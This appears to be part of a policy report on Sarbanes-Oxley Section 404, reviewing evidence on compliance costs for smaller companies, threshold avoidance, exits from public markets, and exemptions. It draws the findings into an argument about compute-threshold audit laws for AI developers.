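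GAO based its conclusion that small companies pay proportionally more on two earlier studies, which found that smaller companies' Section 404 costs were higher as a percentage of assets. The sample can't show this because it doesn't compare small companies with large ones.

### Why the bill grows more slowly than the company

Large companies spend more on internal compliance because they have more to examine. GAO cites a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti of more than 500 respondents from companies that comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. Companies with a single location spent about $700,000 a year on internal compliance, and those with ten or more locations spent about $1.6 million. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion averaged between $1 million and $1.3 million, and those with revenue above $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million.

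These costs rise with size, but far more slowly than revenue does. A company that spends $1 million out of $1 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue. One that spends $1.8 million out of $20 billion spends 0.009 percent. Even among large companies, the larger ones have a considerable advantage.

GAO's data on 2004 audit fees can illustrate how a fixed cost produces this pattern. Suppose the typical company in the smallest group has $50 million in revenue and the typical company in the largest has $5 billion (both figures are invented). At the median rates for companies that filed control reports, the smaller company pays $570,000 (1.14 percent of revenue) and the larger pays $6.5 million (0.13 percent), about eleven times the fee on a hundred times the revenue. A fixed charge of about $510,000 plus 0.12 percent of revenue would produce both fees. The fixed charge would make up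 around 90 percent of the smaller company's fee and 8 percent of the larger one's. Other formulas would fit these two points equally well, but in all of them the fee would rise much more slowly than revenue.

Apart from the problem of spreading a fixed fee, small companies can have too few staff to meet the requirements easily. Internal controls depend on dividing duties among several people, so a company with three accountants may have to hire a fourth. In 2005 GAO surveyed smaller public companies that had complied with Section 404, and about 60 percent of the 158 that responded said dividing duties effectively was difficult. About 81 percent had hired a separate accounting firm or consultant, at prices ranging from $3,000 to more than $1.4 million. A few reported that their chief financial officers and accounting staff had spent as much as 90 percent of their time on compliance before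 the first report. Only 27 percent of the companies GAO contacted responded, so these percentages may not hold for smaller companies in general.

According to a study cited in GAO's 2025 report, large companies can afford sophisticated control systems that reduce the testing an auditor has to do, whereas a small company's auditor may have to test more. The auditor may then charge the small company more because its controls are weaker.

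Being small also has some advantages. COSO, the body that wrote the most widely used framework for internal controls, pointed out that senior managers of a small company often see its transactions directly, and that simple products and a single location make controls easier to evaluate. Small companies could in principle use cheaper, less formal procedures. Judging by the fee data, any savings fell far short of offsetting the disadvantages.

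### Whether costs are still rising

People who work with Section 404 disagree about the trend in compliance costs. Protiviti told GAO that internal costs in its surveys stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023, which it attributed to outsourcing and offshoring. GAO found no significant change in audit fees in its own sample from 2019 to 2023. Fees in that sample rose when companies lost their exemption, so this finding presumably excludes the effect of losing it.

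Audit committee members and representatives of auditors and financial executives told GAO that Section 404(b) costs had generally risen. They blamed PCAOB inspectors, who they said were finding more minor problems and requiring more documentation. One audit committee member said that auditors had spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that the audit fee had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million, out of proportion to the company's growth. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that their inspection approach had remained consistent.

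Both sides could be largely right, because Protiviti measures internal costs while the complaints concern auditors' fees. An unchanged standard can also become more expensive to meet if auditors respond to inspections by documenting more. GAO's fee data are evidence against a general, steep increase since 2019, but they cover 98 companies and begin seven years after the audit committee member's starting point. New technology also complicates the trend, because a new system raises the bill in its first year, when auditors have to test it, but may reduce costs later.

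### What the records leave out

Auditors rarely itemize the attestation, so its price has to be estimated, and the estimates vary by method. Internal costs are even harder to isolate because a company may use the same software for Section 404 and for running its business, and few companies log the hours staff spend finding documents for auditors.

The value placed on staff time can also change the result greatly. The SEC's forecast priced an hour of internal work at $200, and FEI's survey priced it at $50. At the SEC's rate, the $1.34 million in staff time that FEI reported for the first year would have been about $5.35 million, and the total would have been $8.37 million instead of $4.36 million. The choice of rate would also affect the measured gap between small and large companies if one group relies more on its own staff and the other more on consultants.

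None of this casts much doubt on the finding that smaller companies paid a larger share of their revenue or assets. They did so in every comparison by size, whether the data came from fee records or surveys. The size of the gap is much less certain, especially for the smallest companies, most of which never had to buy the attestation.

A higher cost share does not by itself show that competition was lost. For a company with $50 million in revenue, the extra 0.35 percentage points that small companies with control reports paid in 2004 would be $175,000 a year. That would take most of a $200,000 profit but only 3.5% of a $5 million profit, and GAO's comparisons of fees with revenue do not include profits. GAO's 2025 sample also includes only companies that crossed the threshold and paid for the audit, so it leaves out any that sold themselves, left the stock market or held back their growth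 to avoid the audit.

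## Whether Sarbanes-Oxley drove smaller companies out or slowed their growth

Researchers can measure what Section 404 did to smaller companies by comparing those just above and just below its threshold of $75 million in public float, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. A company with a float of $76 million and one with a float of $74 million probably have comparable businesses and access to money, but from 2004 only the larger one had to comply. If nothing else differs between the two sides of the threshold, any gap in audit fees, investment or survival is an effect of the rule.

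Companies below the $75 million threshold were exempt from all of Section 404 until 2007, and since then they have been exempt only from the auditor's attestation. In the years that most of these studies cover, companies above the threshold also had to file their reports sooner, and from 2008 companies below it could publish shorter ones. Comparisons at the threshold therefore measure the combined effect of several rules, of which Section 404 is probably the most expensive.

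### Companies that choose their side

A company can influence which side of the $75 million threshold it falls on, because the SEC's rules measure float on one day a year, the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. Suppose two companies each have a float of $78 million. One has disorderly accounts and expects compliance to cost $1 million a year, so it borrows $4 million, buys back shares and reports a float of $74 million. The other expects compliance to cost $200,000 a year and does nothing. A researcher comparing the two sides will see only the $200,000 cost among companies that comply, and so will underestimate the cost of the rule. The researcher may also conclude that exemption leads companies to borrow, when this one borrowed to stay exempt.

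The threshold is also much easier to cross upward than downward. From 2005 until the SEC changed the exit level in 2020, a company that had crossed the threshold remained subject to the attestation until its float fell below $50 million. The exit rule before 2005 was stricter. So some companies with a $60 million float were exempt and others were not.

### Fees and market value near the threshold

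Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used each company's 2002 float to predict which side of the float threshold it would be on in 2004. Iliev collected the floats of 301 companies by hand. Companies could not have adjusted their 2002 floats in response to Section 404, so anything they did later to stay small does not affect the prediction.

Using this method, Iliev estimated that Section 404 increased audit fees by 98 percent. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) apply that percentage to the median fee of $135,000 that companies with a float of around $95 million paid before the Act, and estimate an increase of $132,000 a year. Companies that complied also reported more conservative earnings, as the law's drafters had intended, but Iliev concluded that compliance on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

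*Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2023) cites Iliev's estimate that small companies given a temporary exemption earned a return about 4 percent higher than other companies. For a company worth $75 million, that is $3 million. An extra $132,000 a year in audit fees, paid indefinitely and discounted at 7 percent, has a present value of about $1.9 million, so investors seem to have expected costs well beyond audit fees.

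However, Gates and Leuschner point out that share prices on key dates may reflect investors' mistaken forecasts, because the requirements were new and regulators still had to write many of the details. Two share-price studies that did not separate companies by size reached opposite conclusions, but almost all of the studies that did found that the Act had sometimes reduced the value of small companies.

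Iliev's estimate covers the first year of compliance. McCallen, Schmardebeck, Shipman and Whited followed the costs to 2015, in research they summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used the threshold to predict which companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million had to comply, and estimated that complying companies paid 50 percent more in audit fees than exempt ones. Regulators had expected costs to start falling in the second year, but the premium did not shrink significantly until 2009 and 2010, and from 2011 it was back near its early level. The researchers attribute the rebound to regulators, who began in 2010 to examine more closely how auditors tested controls. The complaints about inspectors that GAO heard in 2025 are consistent with this explanation.

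A 50 percent premium is much larger than the 19 percent that GAO estimated for companies losing their exemption in the early 2020s. The companies here are smaller, so a fixed cost would add proportionally more to their audit bills. But their floats also vary widely for this kind of study. The largest companies have five times the float of the smallest and would pay more for an audit even without attestation, so the result depends on how well the researchers adjusted for size.

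Another of their estimates seems more vulnerable to this problem. Selling, general and administrative expenses, which the researchers use as a proxy for internal compliance costs, were 25 percent higher at complying companies than at exempt ones. For a company that would otherwise have spent $20 million on these expenses, that is an extra $5 million. But in an SEC survey that Ewens and colleagues cite, companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million reported a median total Section 404 cost of about $510,000, so most of the 25 percent difference probably comes from something other than compliance.

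### How companies stayed small

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied companies' avoidance of the rule. They compared 806 exempt companies with 485 non-exempt companies worth less than $150 million, from June 2003 to December 2005. The two groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to the rule, so Gao and colleagues applied the same definitions to companies from January 1999 to September 2001 and measured how the difference between the groups changed from the earlier period to the later one.

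After the Act, exempt companies invested less in equipment, intangible assets and acquisitions than the comparison predicted. They paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares that outsiders held. In the quarter used to measure float under SEC rules, they also published more bad news and reported lower earnings, both of which tend to lower the share price. Companies far below the threshold had less incentive to do these things and did them less. The methods appear to have worked, because companies that used them were more likely to have a float under $75 million the following year.

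The fall in investment matters most for competition, because a company that cancels a new factory gives up growth, whereas one that swaps shares for debt changes how it finances its business. Ewens and colleagues did not find the same effect when they compared companies just below and just above three size thresholds, including the one at $75 million, in years when each threshold applied and in years when it did not. Companies just below an active threshold had more debt, paid out more to shareholders and released more bad news in the second quarter, though not in the third. Their investment, total assets and profitability did not change significantly.

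Neither result settles the question. Ewens and colleagues compared companies of nearly the same size, which made the comparison fairer but the sample smaller. Some of their estimates for investment were in the same direction as Gao and colleagues' finding but were too imprecise to be conclusive. Gao and colleagues studied a wider range of companies, but their exempt group may have cut investment for some other reason that affected the smallest companies most. Companies clearly managed their float, but it is much less clear that their businesses grew more slowly.

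*A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You, 2012) found that the drop in market value was temporary. In its sample of 257 companies, those trying to avoid compliance lost value in the quarter when the measurement was taken, while comparison companies gained. Avoidance was more likely where the chief executive had more power, which suggests that some managers were protecting themselves from scrutiny rather than saving shareholders money. But Gao and colleagues found no sign of weaker governance at the companies that stayed small, and Ewens and colleagues got similar cost estimates after dropping the companies with the fewest institutional shareholders and the least independent boards.

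### Inferring the cost from the avoidance

If a company gives something up to stay below a threshold, crossing it must look more expensive than what it gave up. Bunching estimation uses this idea to put a price on a rule. "Bunching" means that unusually many companies report a size just under the threshold. The method has four steps:

1. Count the companies at each level of float in years when the threshold applies.
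2. Estimate how many there would have been at each level without it, either from years before the threshold existed or by drawing a smooth curve through the counts well away from it.
3. Use the excess below the threshold to work out the natural size of the largest company that shrank to avoid the rule.
4. Calculate what shrinking cost that company. It was just about indifferent between shrinking and complying, so compliance must have cost it roughly the same amount.

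The third step needs some geometry. Suppose that without the rule there would be ten companies for every $1 million of float, and that every company between $75 million and $95 million shrinks to just under $75 million. That moves 200 companies. Now count all companies up to a given float. At $75 million, the actual count is 200 higher than it would have been without the rule. The gap narrows as float rises and disappears at $95 million, so on a graph it forms a triangle 200 high and 20 wide, with an area of 2,000. A researcher can measure the area and work backward:

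distance shrunk = √(2 × area ÷ companies per $1 million) = √(2 × 2,000 ÷ 10) = 20

Ewens and colleagues use the area, rather than a spike just below the threshold, because companies can't control their share prices and often end up well below the threshold. They also allow for companies that can't adjust their float at all.

For 2003 to 2007, they found that the largest company to shrink below $75 million had a natural float of about $95 million. Replacing enough equity with debt to get below the threshold would increase its debt ratio by 10.8 percentage points. Using an earlier study's figures for the cost of excess debt, they estimated the loss at $122,000 a year. The table shows their results for all three thresholds, from the 2022 draft.

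| Threshold | What a company above it must do or loses | Years | Natural float of largest company to shrink | Increase in debt ratio (points) | Annual net cost of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | Fuller disclosure | 1994–2007 | $27 million | 5.6 | $26,000 |
| $75 million | Section 404, earlier filing | 2003–2007 | $95 million | 10.8 | $122,000 |
| $700 million | Loss of "emerging growth" benefits, including exemption from the attestation | 2012–2018 | $838 million | 7.3 | $713,000 |

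These are net costs to the company. They include staff time and the harm from revealing information to competitors, minus private benefits such as cheaper capital, but they leave out any benefit to the public. They depend heavily on the estimated cost of debt, because the method uses that one number to convert all avoidance into money. Ewens and colleagues got similar results with a different estimate of that cost.

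The journal version is Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024). According to Columbia Business School, where two of the authors teach, each set of rules costs companies near its threshold between 1.2 and 1.8 percent of their market value. *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors* (2025) cites the journal version for a cost of 1.8 percent, or $132,000 a year, at the $75 million threshold. The draft put this cost at 0.73 percent. Since the dollar amount hardly changed, the percentage probably rose because the journal version divides by the market value of the shares instead of the value of the whole firm, including its debt.

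For the median public company, the total is 4.3 percent of market value, up from 4.1 percent in the draft. This estimate is less direct than those near the thresholds. In the draft, the median company had a float of $102 million. The researchers took the $713,000 from companies about eight times as large and scaled it down to $293,000 a year, using the rate at which audit fees rise with float. Paid indefinitely and discounted at 7 percent, that is worth about $4.2 million, or 4.1 percent of the median company's float. The total will be wrong if the rules behind the $713,000 affect newly listed companies in ways that don't apply to an ordinary company of the median size.

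Section 404 costs are also regressive. The researchers estimated that they rise by 0.456 percent when float rises by 1 percent, so a company with ten times the float pays only about 2.9 times as much. After 2002, the burden relative to profits rose sharply for companies with floats between $75 million and $700 million.

### Whether the bunching was large

Dharmapala gave less weight to the avoidance at $75 million in a bunching study first circulated in 2016. The study used software to extract float from companies' annual reports for 1993 to 2015 and examined companies with floats between $50 million and $150 million. Each observation covered one company in one year. The study excluded 1,508 observations of companies that had probably already crossed the threshold and so had little reason to stay under it, leaving 10,093 from the years after the Act.

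There was no detectable bunching before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, the range from $66 million to $75 million contained 151 more observations than the 1,121 that a smooth curve predicted, or about 12 extra companies a year. Companies were willing to shrink by about $1.2 million, which is the excess divided by the predicted number of observations per $1 million of float. Of the 151 extra observations, 146 came from 2003 to 2009. Only 5 came from 2010 to 2015, and the data rule out more than 44 in that period with 95 percent confidence.

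Dharmapala's estimate that companies were willing to shrink by $1.2 million is far below the $20 million that Ewens and colleagues found at the same threshold. The difference in years studied explains little of the gap, since Dharmapala's figure for 2003 to 2009 is still only $1.6 million. How each study counts avoidance probably explains more. Dharmapala's simple calculation assumes every company can respond and hit its target exactly. A company that cut its float from $80 million to $60 million, to leave room for a rise in its share price, would fall outside the range in which Dharmapala looks for extra companies. Ewens and colleagues' method counts that company and corrects for those that can't respond, but it may also count unrelated changes in company sizes between the two periods. Ewens and colleagues checked for this at three float levels where no rule applied and found no bunching.

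Dharmapala's data give some reason to doubt the estimate. Companies that bunch below the threshold should leave an equal gap above it, but only 56 observations were missing there. Using company sizes from before the Act as the baseline made the excess below and the gap above match, at 107 observations each, and reduced the estimated shrinkage to about $0.8 million.

The studies disagree more about how companies behave than about what the rule costs. Few companies will shrink if shrinking is expensive, even when the rule costs a lot, and Dharmapala acknowledges that the cost can't be inferred from the amount of bunching alone. Ewens and colleagues get a dollar figure by assuming that companies manage their float only by borrowing, which Dharmapala considers a strong assumption. Their estimate of $122,000 a year was about 6.3 percent of net income for a company at the $75 million threshold,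 which is enough to matter to its owners but unlikely to close a profitable business.

Ewens and colleagues' results do conflict with Dharmapala's over the later years. Ewens and colleagues repeated their estimate at the $75 million threshold for 2008 to 2018 and got a cost of $156,000 a year, slightly higher than their earlier estimate, but Dharmapala found almost no avoidance in those years. By then, companies below the threshold could also publish shorter reports, which should have made staying below it more attractive. McCallen and colleagues found that the audit fee premium recovered from 2011, so it is also hard to argue that bunching stopped because compliance had become cheap.

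The end of bunching below the threshold is weak evidence that the costs disappeared, because bunching might have stopped for other reasons. From 2007 a company below the threshold still had to carry out the Section 404(a) assessment, so staying small saved it less. From 2012 the exemption for emerging growth companies covered many newly listed companies with a float above $75 million. Dharmapala also suggests that the companies with the most to lose may have bunched early and then outgrown the threshold.

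### Companies that left the stock market

A public company can escape Section 404 altogether by ending its registration with the SEC. A private acquirer can buy all its stock, which is called going private, or the company can cash out enough small shareholders to have fewer than 300 left, which is called going dark. In both cases the business may carry on as before.

More companies left the public markets after the Act, but the stock market was weak at the time and private buyers had plenty of money. Gates and Leuschner describe a 2006 Kauffman-RAND Institute study that tried to isolate the law's effect by comparing American companies with foreign ones that faced similar markets but not the Act. Among American companies worth less than $15 million, the tendency to go private rose by 53 percent in the first year, then fell to roughly its earlier level by the second. This brief rise would make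 sense if the Act pushed out companies that were already close to leaving.

The numbers were small. Dharmapala calculates them from Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley (2009), which is probably the published version of the same research. Private acquirers bought about 86 small public companies in the two and a half years before the Act and about 110 in a slightly shorter period after it. The difference of 24 is a simple before-and-after comparison that does not adjust for market conditions.

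Allen groups Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008) with other studies that found smaller companies with thinly traded shares and poorer financial reporting were more likely to leave after the Act. Ewens and colleagues cite the same paper as finding little evidence that regulation led companies to go private. Both descriptions can be correct if the increase in exits came from companies going dark rather than private. Gates and Leuschner note that the companies leaving may have been opaque, risky or prone to misstating their accounts, in which case their exit may have helped investors.

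The effect is hard to find over a longer period. Ewens and colleagues followed 4,217 public companies from 1995 to 2017 and found that those facing higher regulatory costs were no more likely to go private and, if anything, slightly less likely. They suggest that a company can't recover what it has already spent on its control system by going private. For the same reason, a fixed cost can deter newcomers without driving out established firms.

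None of these studies counts the competitors in a product market. A company that leaves the stock market remains a competitor unless it closes or a rival buys it, and a private owner may even invest more in it than the stock market would have. Leaving also means giving up an important source of capital, which could slow the company's growth later, but the exit studies do not follow companies long enough to show whether it does.

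### Research and patents at young companies

Allen, Valentine and Lewis-Western came closer to studying the product market by measuring innovation. They studied early-stage companies, which they define as those that invest heavily, raise outside money and don't yet make a profit. In the year the attestation took effect, these companies had an average market value of $564 million, so many were far above the $75 million threshold. The researchers compared the early-stage companies that had to obtain the attestation with mature companies that also had to, and with early-stage companies that were exempt.

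After the attestation became compulsory, the young companies spent less on research and development and produced fewer patents. Compliance costs could explain both declines. But the companies' patents also led to less follow-on work by others and were concentrated in fewer fields, even after the researchers controlled for research spending. Allen's explanation is that formal controls move decisions up the hierarchy and discourage the quick experiments that new products depend on. If so, a cheaper audit would solve only part of the problem.

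Mature companies were less likely to suffer and more likely to gain, mainly through fewer corrections to their accounts. This may have strengthened established companies relative to younger ones, the pattern entrenchment would produce. However, the study did not measure market shares or prices, and Allen's testimony does not give the size of the decline in research or patents. The young companies that had to comply were also generally larger than the exempt ones, and larger companies may have been moving toward safer research anyway. The comparison with mature companies helps rule that out, but mature companies do a different kind of research.

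Allen also reports that young companies were more likely than mature ones to leave the stock market after the Act, but cautions against reading that as cause and effect.

### Companies that never joined it

The number of companies listed on American exchanges has fallen from more than 8,000 in the 1990s to about 4,000, according to Columbia Business School. Earlier research that Ewens and colleagues cite attributes about half of the decline to fewer companies joining and half to more leaving. If regulation discouraged companies from joining, counts of exits would not include that effect.

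Ewens and colleagues examined this with data on 21,066 companies backed by venture capital between 1992 and 2018, of which 1,957 went public. They estimated the regulatory costs each company would have faced as a public company in each year, then tested whether higher costs made it less likely to go public. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely values are spread) in these costs reduced the chance of going public by 7 percent in the draft and 6.5 percent in the journal version.

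They then estimated how likely companies would have been to go public after 2000 under different rules. A company's chance of going public in a given year had fallen by about 6 percentage points, to 0.95 percent. It would have been 0.96 percent without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and about 1.4 percent without any of the regulatory costs they had measured. All the measured costs together therefore explain 0.445 points, which is 7.4 percent of the decline, or 7.3 percent according to Columbia Business School. They would explain an even smaller share of the fall in the total number of public companies, since about half of that fall came from companies leaving the public markets.

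The same estimate implies that without the measured costs, there would have been 70.6 new listings of venture-backed companies a year instead of 50.2, an increase of about 40 percent. The additional listings would have offset 22 percent of the fall in their yearly number. Regulatory costs can keep many companies off the stock market and still explain little of the decline, because the decline was so steep. Ewens and colleagues think other causes mattered more, including the growth of private funding and changes in how companies buy one another. Other studies that Allen reviews trace the fall in listings to trends that began before the Act.

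About 82 percent of the venture-backed companies would have had a float below the $75 million threshold when they listed, so the attestation would not have applied to them. The tiny effect of Sarbanes-Oxley alone therefore shows that a costly rule with a generous exemption did little to discourage newcomers. It is much weaker evidence of what the attestation would have done if every new public company had needed one.

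The evidence on costs and listings is therefore compatible. Section 404 was expensive for companies that had to comply, some of them rearranged their finances to avoid it, and young ones may have done less research because of it. Yet it probably accounts for very little of the decline in public companies, and most companies that stayed private could keep competing for customers with money from private investors. Staying private would not exempt a developer from an AI audit law that covers every developer above a computing threshold. A developer could avoid the audit only by training a smaller model or giving up frontier development, and either choice would directly affect competition.

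## What happened when smaller companies were exempted

Congress and the SEC dealt with complaints about Section 404(b) mainly by exempting more companies from it. By 2024, about 54 percent of the companies that filed annual reports on domestic forms did not need an auditor's attestation of their internal controls, judging by the counts in the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). That proposal would exempt most of the others. The exemptions let researchers study what small companies gain, and what their investors lose, without the attestation.

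### From postponement to exemption

Companies with a float under $75 million never had to buy an attestation. The SEC kept postponing their compliance from 2003 to 2009 because it thought they might have more difficulty preparing reports on their controls. Congress permanently exempted them in July 2010.

Investors seem to have welcomed the postponements. Companies end their financial years in different months, so the same announcement gave some of them more extra time than others. Ivy Zhang, in a 2007 study that the SEC cites, found that small companies with longer extensions gained 1.3 percent in market value relative to those with shorter ones, or about $286,000 for a company at the group's median value of $22 million. Among companies above the threshold, whose median value was $509 million, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Investors apparently expected the attestation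 to cost the smallest companies more than it was worth, but there is no clear sign that they expected this for larger ones.

Congress also asked the SEC how to reduce the burden on companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million. The SEC's staff reported in April 2011 that costs had fallen since the 2007 simplification, and that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose weaknesses their managers had not reported. The staff did not recommend changing which companies needed the attestation. A year later Congress exempted emerging growth companies anyway. A company can lose that status before its five years are up, for instance if its float reaches $700 million or it issues more than $1 billion of debt in three years. GAO cites a study in which 17 of 40 companies lost it within two years.

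The SEC gave a different rationale for exempting low-revenue companies in 2020. It argued that these companies have little income from which to pay a fixed cost, and that with few sales they are less likely to misstate when they earned their revenue. It estimated that each exempted company would save about $210,000 a year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies* (2020).

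The SEC's 2020 final rule, *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions*, lists who supported and who opposed the exemption. Many supporters were drug developers and small banks that stood to save money. The opponents included Deloitte, Grant Thornton and other audit firms, which sell attestations. Investor groups and several accounting professors, who had no audit fees at stake, also opposed it or asked for more research.

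### What companies did with the savings

Several companies told the SEC they would spend the savings on scientists and clinical trials, according to GAO. One biotechnology company expected to save about $1 million in 2020 and put it into research. That is nearly five times the average savings the SEC estimated, and the company had an interest in the exemption.

Studies of what companies did had similar results. Dambra and Gustafson (2021), whom the SEC cites, found that newly public companies with relief under the 2012 law invested more, and more efficiently, especially in innovative projects. They concluded that managers take on fewer risky projects because of the burdens of being a public company, which is close to Allen's explanation for the fall in patents at young companies. Audit committee members told GAO that the exemption also gave small companies more time to build their controls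 before an auditor had to examine them.

It's hard to say how much of this the attestation exemption caused, because the 2012 law also let emerging growth companies publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, disclose less about executive pay, delay adopting new accounting standards and sound out large investors before an offering. The exemption's effect on new listings is uncertain for the same reason. Mengyao Cheng (2023), whom GAO cites, found that emerging growth companies that had publicly filed for an offering were about 33 percent more likely than other companies to complete it. But the yearly number of offerings rose in 2013, then declined, and stayed below its 2013 level even during the 2020 and 2021 recovery.

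Whether exempt companies stayed independent may matter more for competition. In another study GAO reviewed, Bova and colleagues (2014) found that the costs of going public and complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act led some small private companies to sell themselves to a public company instead of listing. According to the SEC, Chhaochharia, Otto and Vig (2011) found that exempting small companies from Section 404 reduced takeovers involving them. These findings suggest that costly verification can push small companies to sell to larger ones, as in the example of the forty-person developer.

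Takeovers may also have dropped because buyers didn't trust some exempt companies' figures. Amel-Zadeh and Zhang (2015), whom the SEC also cites, found that companies that had recently corrected their accounts were less likely to become takeover targets. Also, an acquisition removes a competitor only if the buyer was in the same market.

### Errors in the accounts of exempt companies

Researchers usually measure the reliability of accounts by counting restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. For 2014 to 2016, the SEC calculated how many companies in each class made material restatements, meaning corrections large enough to matter to investors. GAO reproduces the results.

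| Year of the accounts | Exempt, float under $75 million | Exempt, emerging growth | Attested, float $75–700 million | Attested, float $700 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| 2015 | 2.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2016 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Average | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

Exempt companies outside the emerging growth class restated their financial results about as often as the smaller companies that had an attestation. Emerging growth companies restated about one and a half times as often as either group. They are generally younger and have newer accounting systems, so their higher rate may be due more to age than to the exemption.

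The similar restatement rates in the first and third columns are less reassuring than they look. Many of the smallest companies have little or no revenue, and the SEC notes that such companies tend to restate less. If their accounts are simpler, they should have restated less often than the attested companies, but they did not. Errors also lead to restatements only when someone finds them. If exempt companies' errors are more likely to go unnoticed, their restatement rate understates their true error rate by an unknown amount.

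Later figures look worse for exempt companies. GAO cites data from the research firm Ideagen Audit Analytics showing that exempt companies made 77 percent of all restatements in 2021, although they were 49 percent of filers. But 60 percent of the exempt companies' restatements came from special purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that raise money to buy a private business. Without the shells, the exempt share would be about 57 percent. In 2023 the exempt share was 62 percent. If exempt companies were still 49 percent of filers that year, they restated about 1.7 times as often as other filers.

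These figures are consistent with the SEC's rates because the comparison groups differ. The Ideagen data compare exempt companies with all others, including the largest, which restate least. The SEC's table allows a comparison with attested companies closer in size, which shows no gap except for emerging growth companies. The SEC's more recent data, in its 2026 proposal, show much the same pattern.

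Exempt companies are far more likely to report problems with their controls. In recent years, according to the SEC, managers reported at least one material weakness at about 42 percent of companies in its smallest class, 16 percent in the middle class and 5 percent in the largest. About a quarter of companies in the smallest class had reported ineffective controls four years in a row, compared with about 4 percent in the middle class. Many exempt companies therefore admit that their controls are weak without an auditor's opinion, and then don't fix them. Requiring an attestation might push them to fix the problems, but they may also lack the staff. Companies in the middle class are larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to attestation and how much to staffing.

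The 2020 exemption offers a cleaner test. The working paper *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit Requirement* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) compares how companies with revenue under $100 million and companies just over that line changed after the exemption. Material weaknesses and misstatements did not increase at the exempt companies relative to the others. Neither did abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments not explained by a company's business that can indicate manipulated earnings.

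This is probably the best evidence that some companies can go without attestation with little loss of accuracy in their accounts. But it covers only the first few years, and auditors had recently examined the exempted companies' controls. If controls deteriorate slowly, the damage would appear later. Reported weaknesses are also an imperfect measure, because a company without an attestation may find fewer of them.

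### How much attestation catches

An exemption removes less protection if attestations often miss problems, and several studies suggest they do. Radu and Zanella (2023), whom GAO cites, looked at companies that later had to restate their accounts. Auditors had given 34 percent of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the misstatement or the year before. The other 66 percent had received a favorable opinion, which the auditors revised only after the problem became public. Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) studied 127 cases of accounting fraud and found that auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 (28 percent).

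A warning that precedes a third of failures can still be useful if sound companies rarely receive one. According to the SEC's recent figures, 5 to 16 percent of attested companies report a weakness in a given year. The 34 percent in Radu and Zanella's sample is much higher, but it covers an earlier period and more than one year per company. Donelson and colleagues found that a reported weakness predicted the discovery of fraud within three years. However, a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, found that reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

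Both samples include only companies where something had already gone wrong, so they leave out any company that repaired its controls because an auditor was coming and never had to restate. The reports can't show how often this happens. According to the SEC, managers and auditors at companies that need the attestation report weaknesses at nearly identical rates because each side learns what the other has found.

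### What investors charge for less information

If investors trust an exempt company less, they should pay less for its shares. One sign of lower trust is underpricing, which happens when a company going public sells its shares for less than they trade for soon afterward. If a company sells 10 million shares at $10 and the price closes at $12 on the first day, the company has raised $100 million for shares that the market values at $120 million. Another sign is a wide bid-ask spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept. The spread tends to widen when traders fear that others know more than they do.

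Emerging growth companies did worse on both measures. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon (2017), whom GAO and the SEC cite, found more underpricing among them than among similar companies that went public before the 2012 law. Barth, Landsman and Taylor (2017) found significantly larger bid-ask spreads. Yu and colleagues (2021) found that emerging growth companies paid lower fees to the banks that sold their shares but lost money through underpricing.

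These studies measure the effect of the whole 2012 package. The attestation is probably not the main cause of the underpricing, because underpricing occurs before the company files the first annual report that could include an attestation. Most eligible companies accepted the lighter rules, and Chaplinsky and colleagues infer that these companies expected to gain more than they lost.

Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2009) measured something closer to the attestation itself by studying companies that had reported weak controls and later received a clean opinion from their auditor. According to the SEC, the return that investors required on the shares fell by an average of 1.51 percentage points around the disclosure of that opinion. But investors learned from the opinion both that the company had repaired its controls and that an outsider had confirmed the repair, and the outside confirmation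 may account for only a small part of the fall.

Even a small part of the reduction in required return that Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found could pay for the audit at a company of moderate size. At a company whose shares are worth $100 million, an attestation costing $210,000 a year breaks even if it lowers the required return by 0.21 percentage points, about a seventh of that reduction. A company worth $20 million would need a reduction of 1.05 points for the same attestation. Small companies therefore remain at a disadvantage despite the benefit to investors, because they have less capital on which to save.

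### Companies that buy it anyway

Exempt companies can still buy an attestation, but very few do. According to the SEC, at most about 7 percent did in any year from 2005 to 2011, and fewer than 6 percent did in 2024. McCallen and colleagues found that the companies exempted in 2020 rarely bought one, although they had already paid to set up the process. Some of the exempt companies that bought one may be banks that had to, because federal bank rules require attestations from some banks that the SEC exempts.

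The simplest explanation is that an attestation usually costs an exempt company more than it brings in. This weakens the idea that verification helps newcomers by making them credible. If customers, lenders and investors rewarded verification generously, far more small companies would pay for it.

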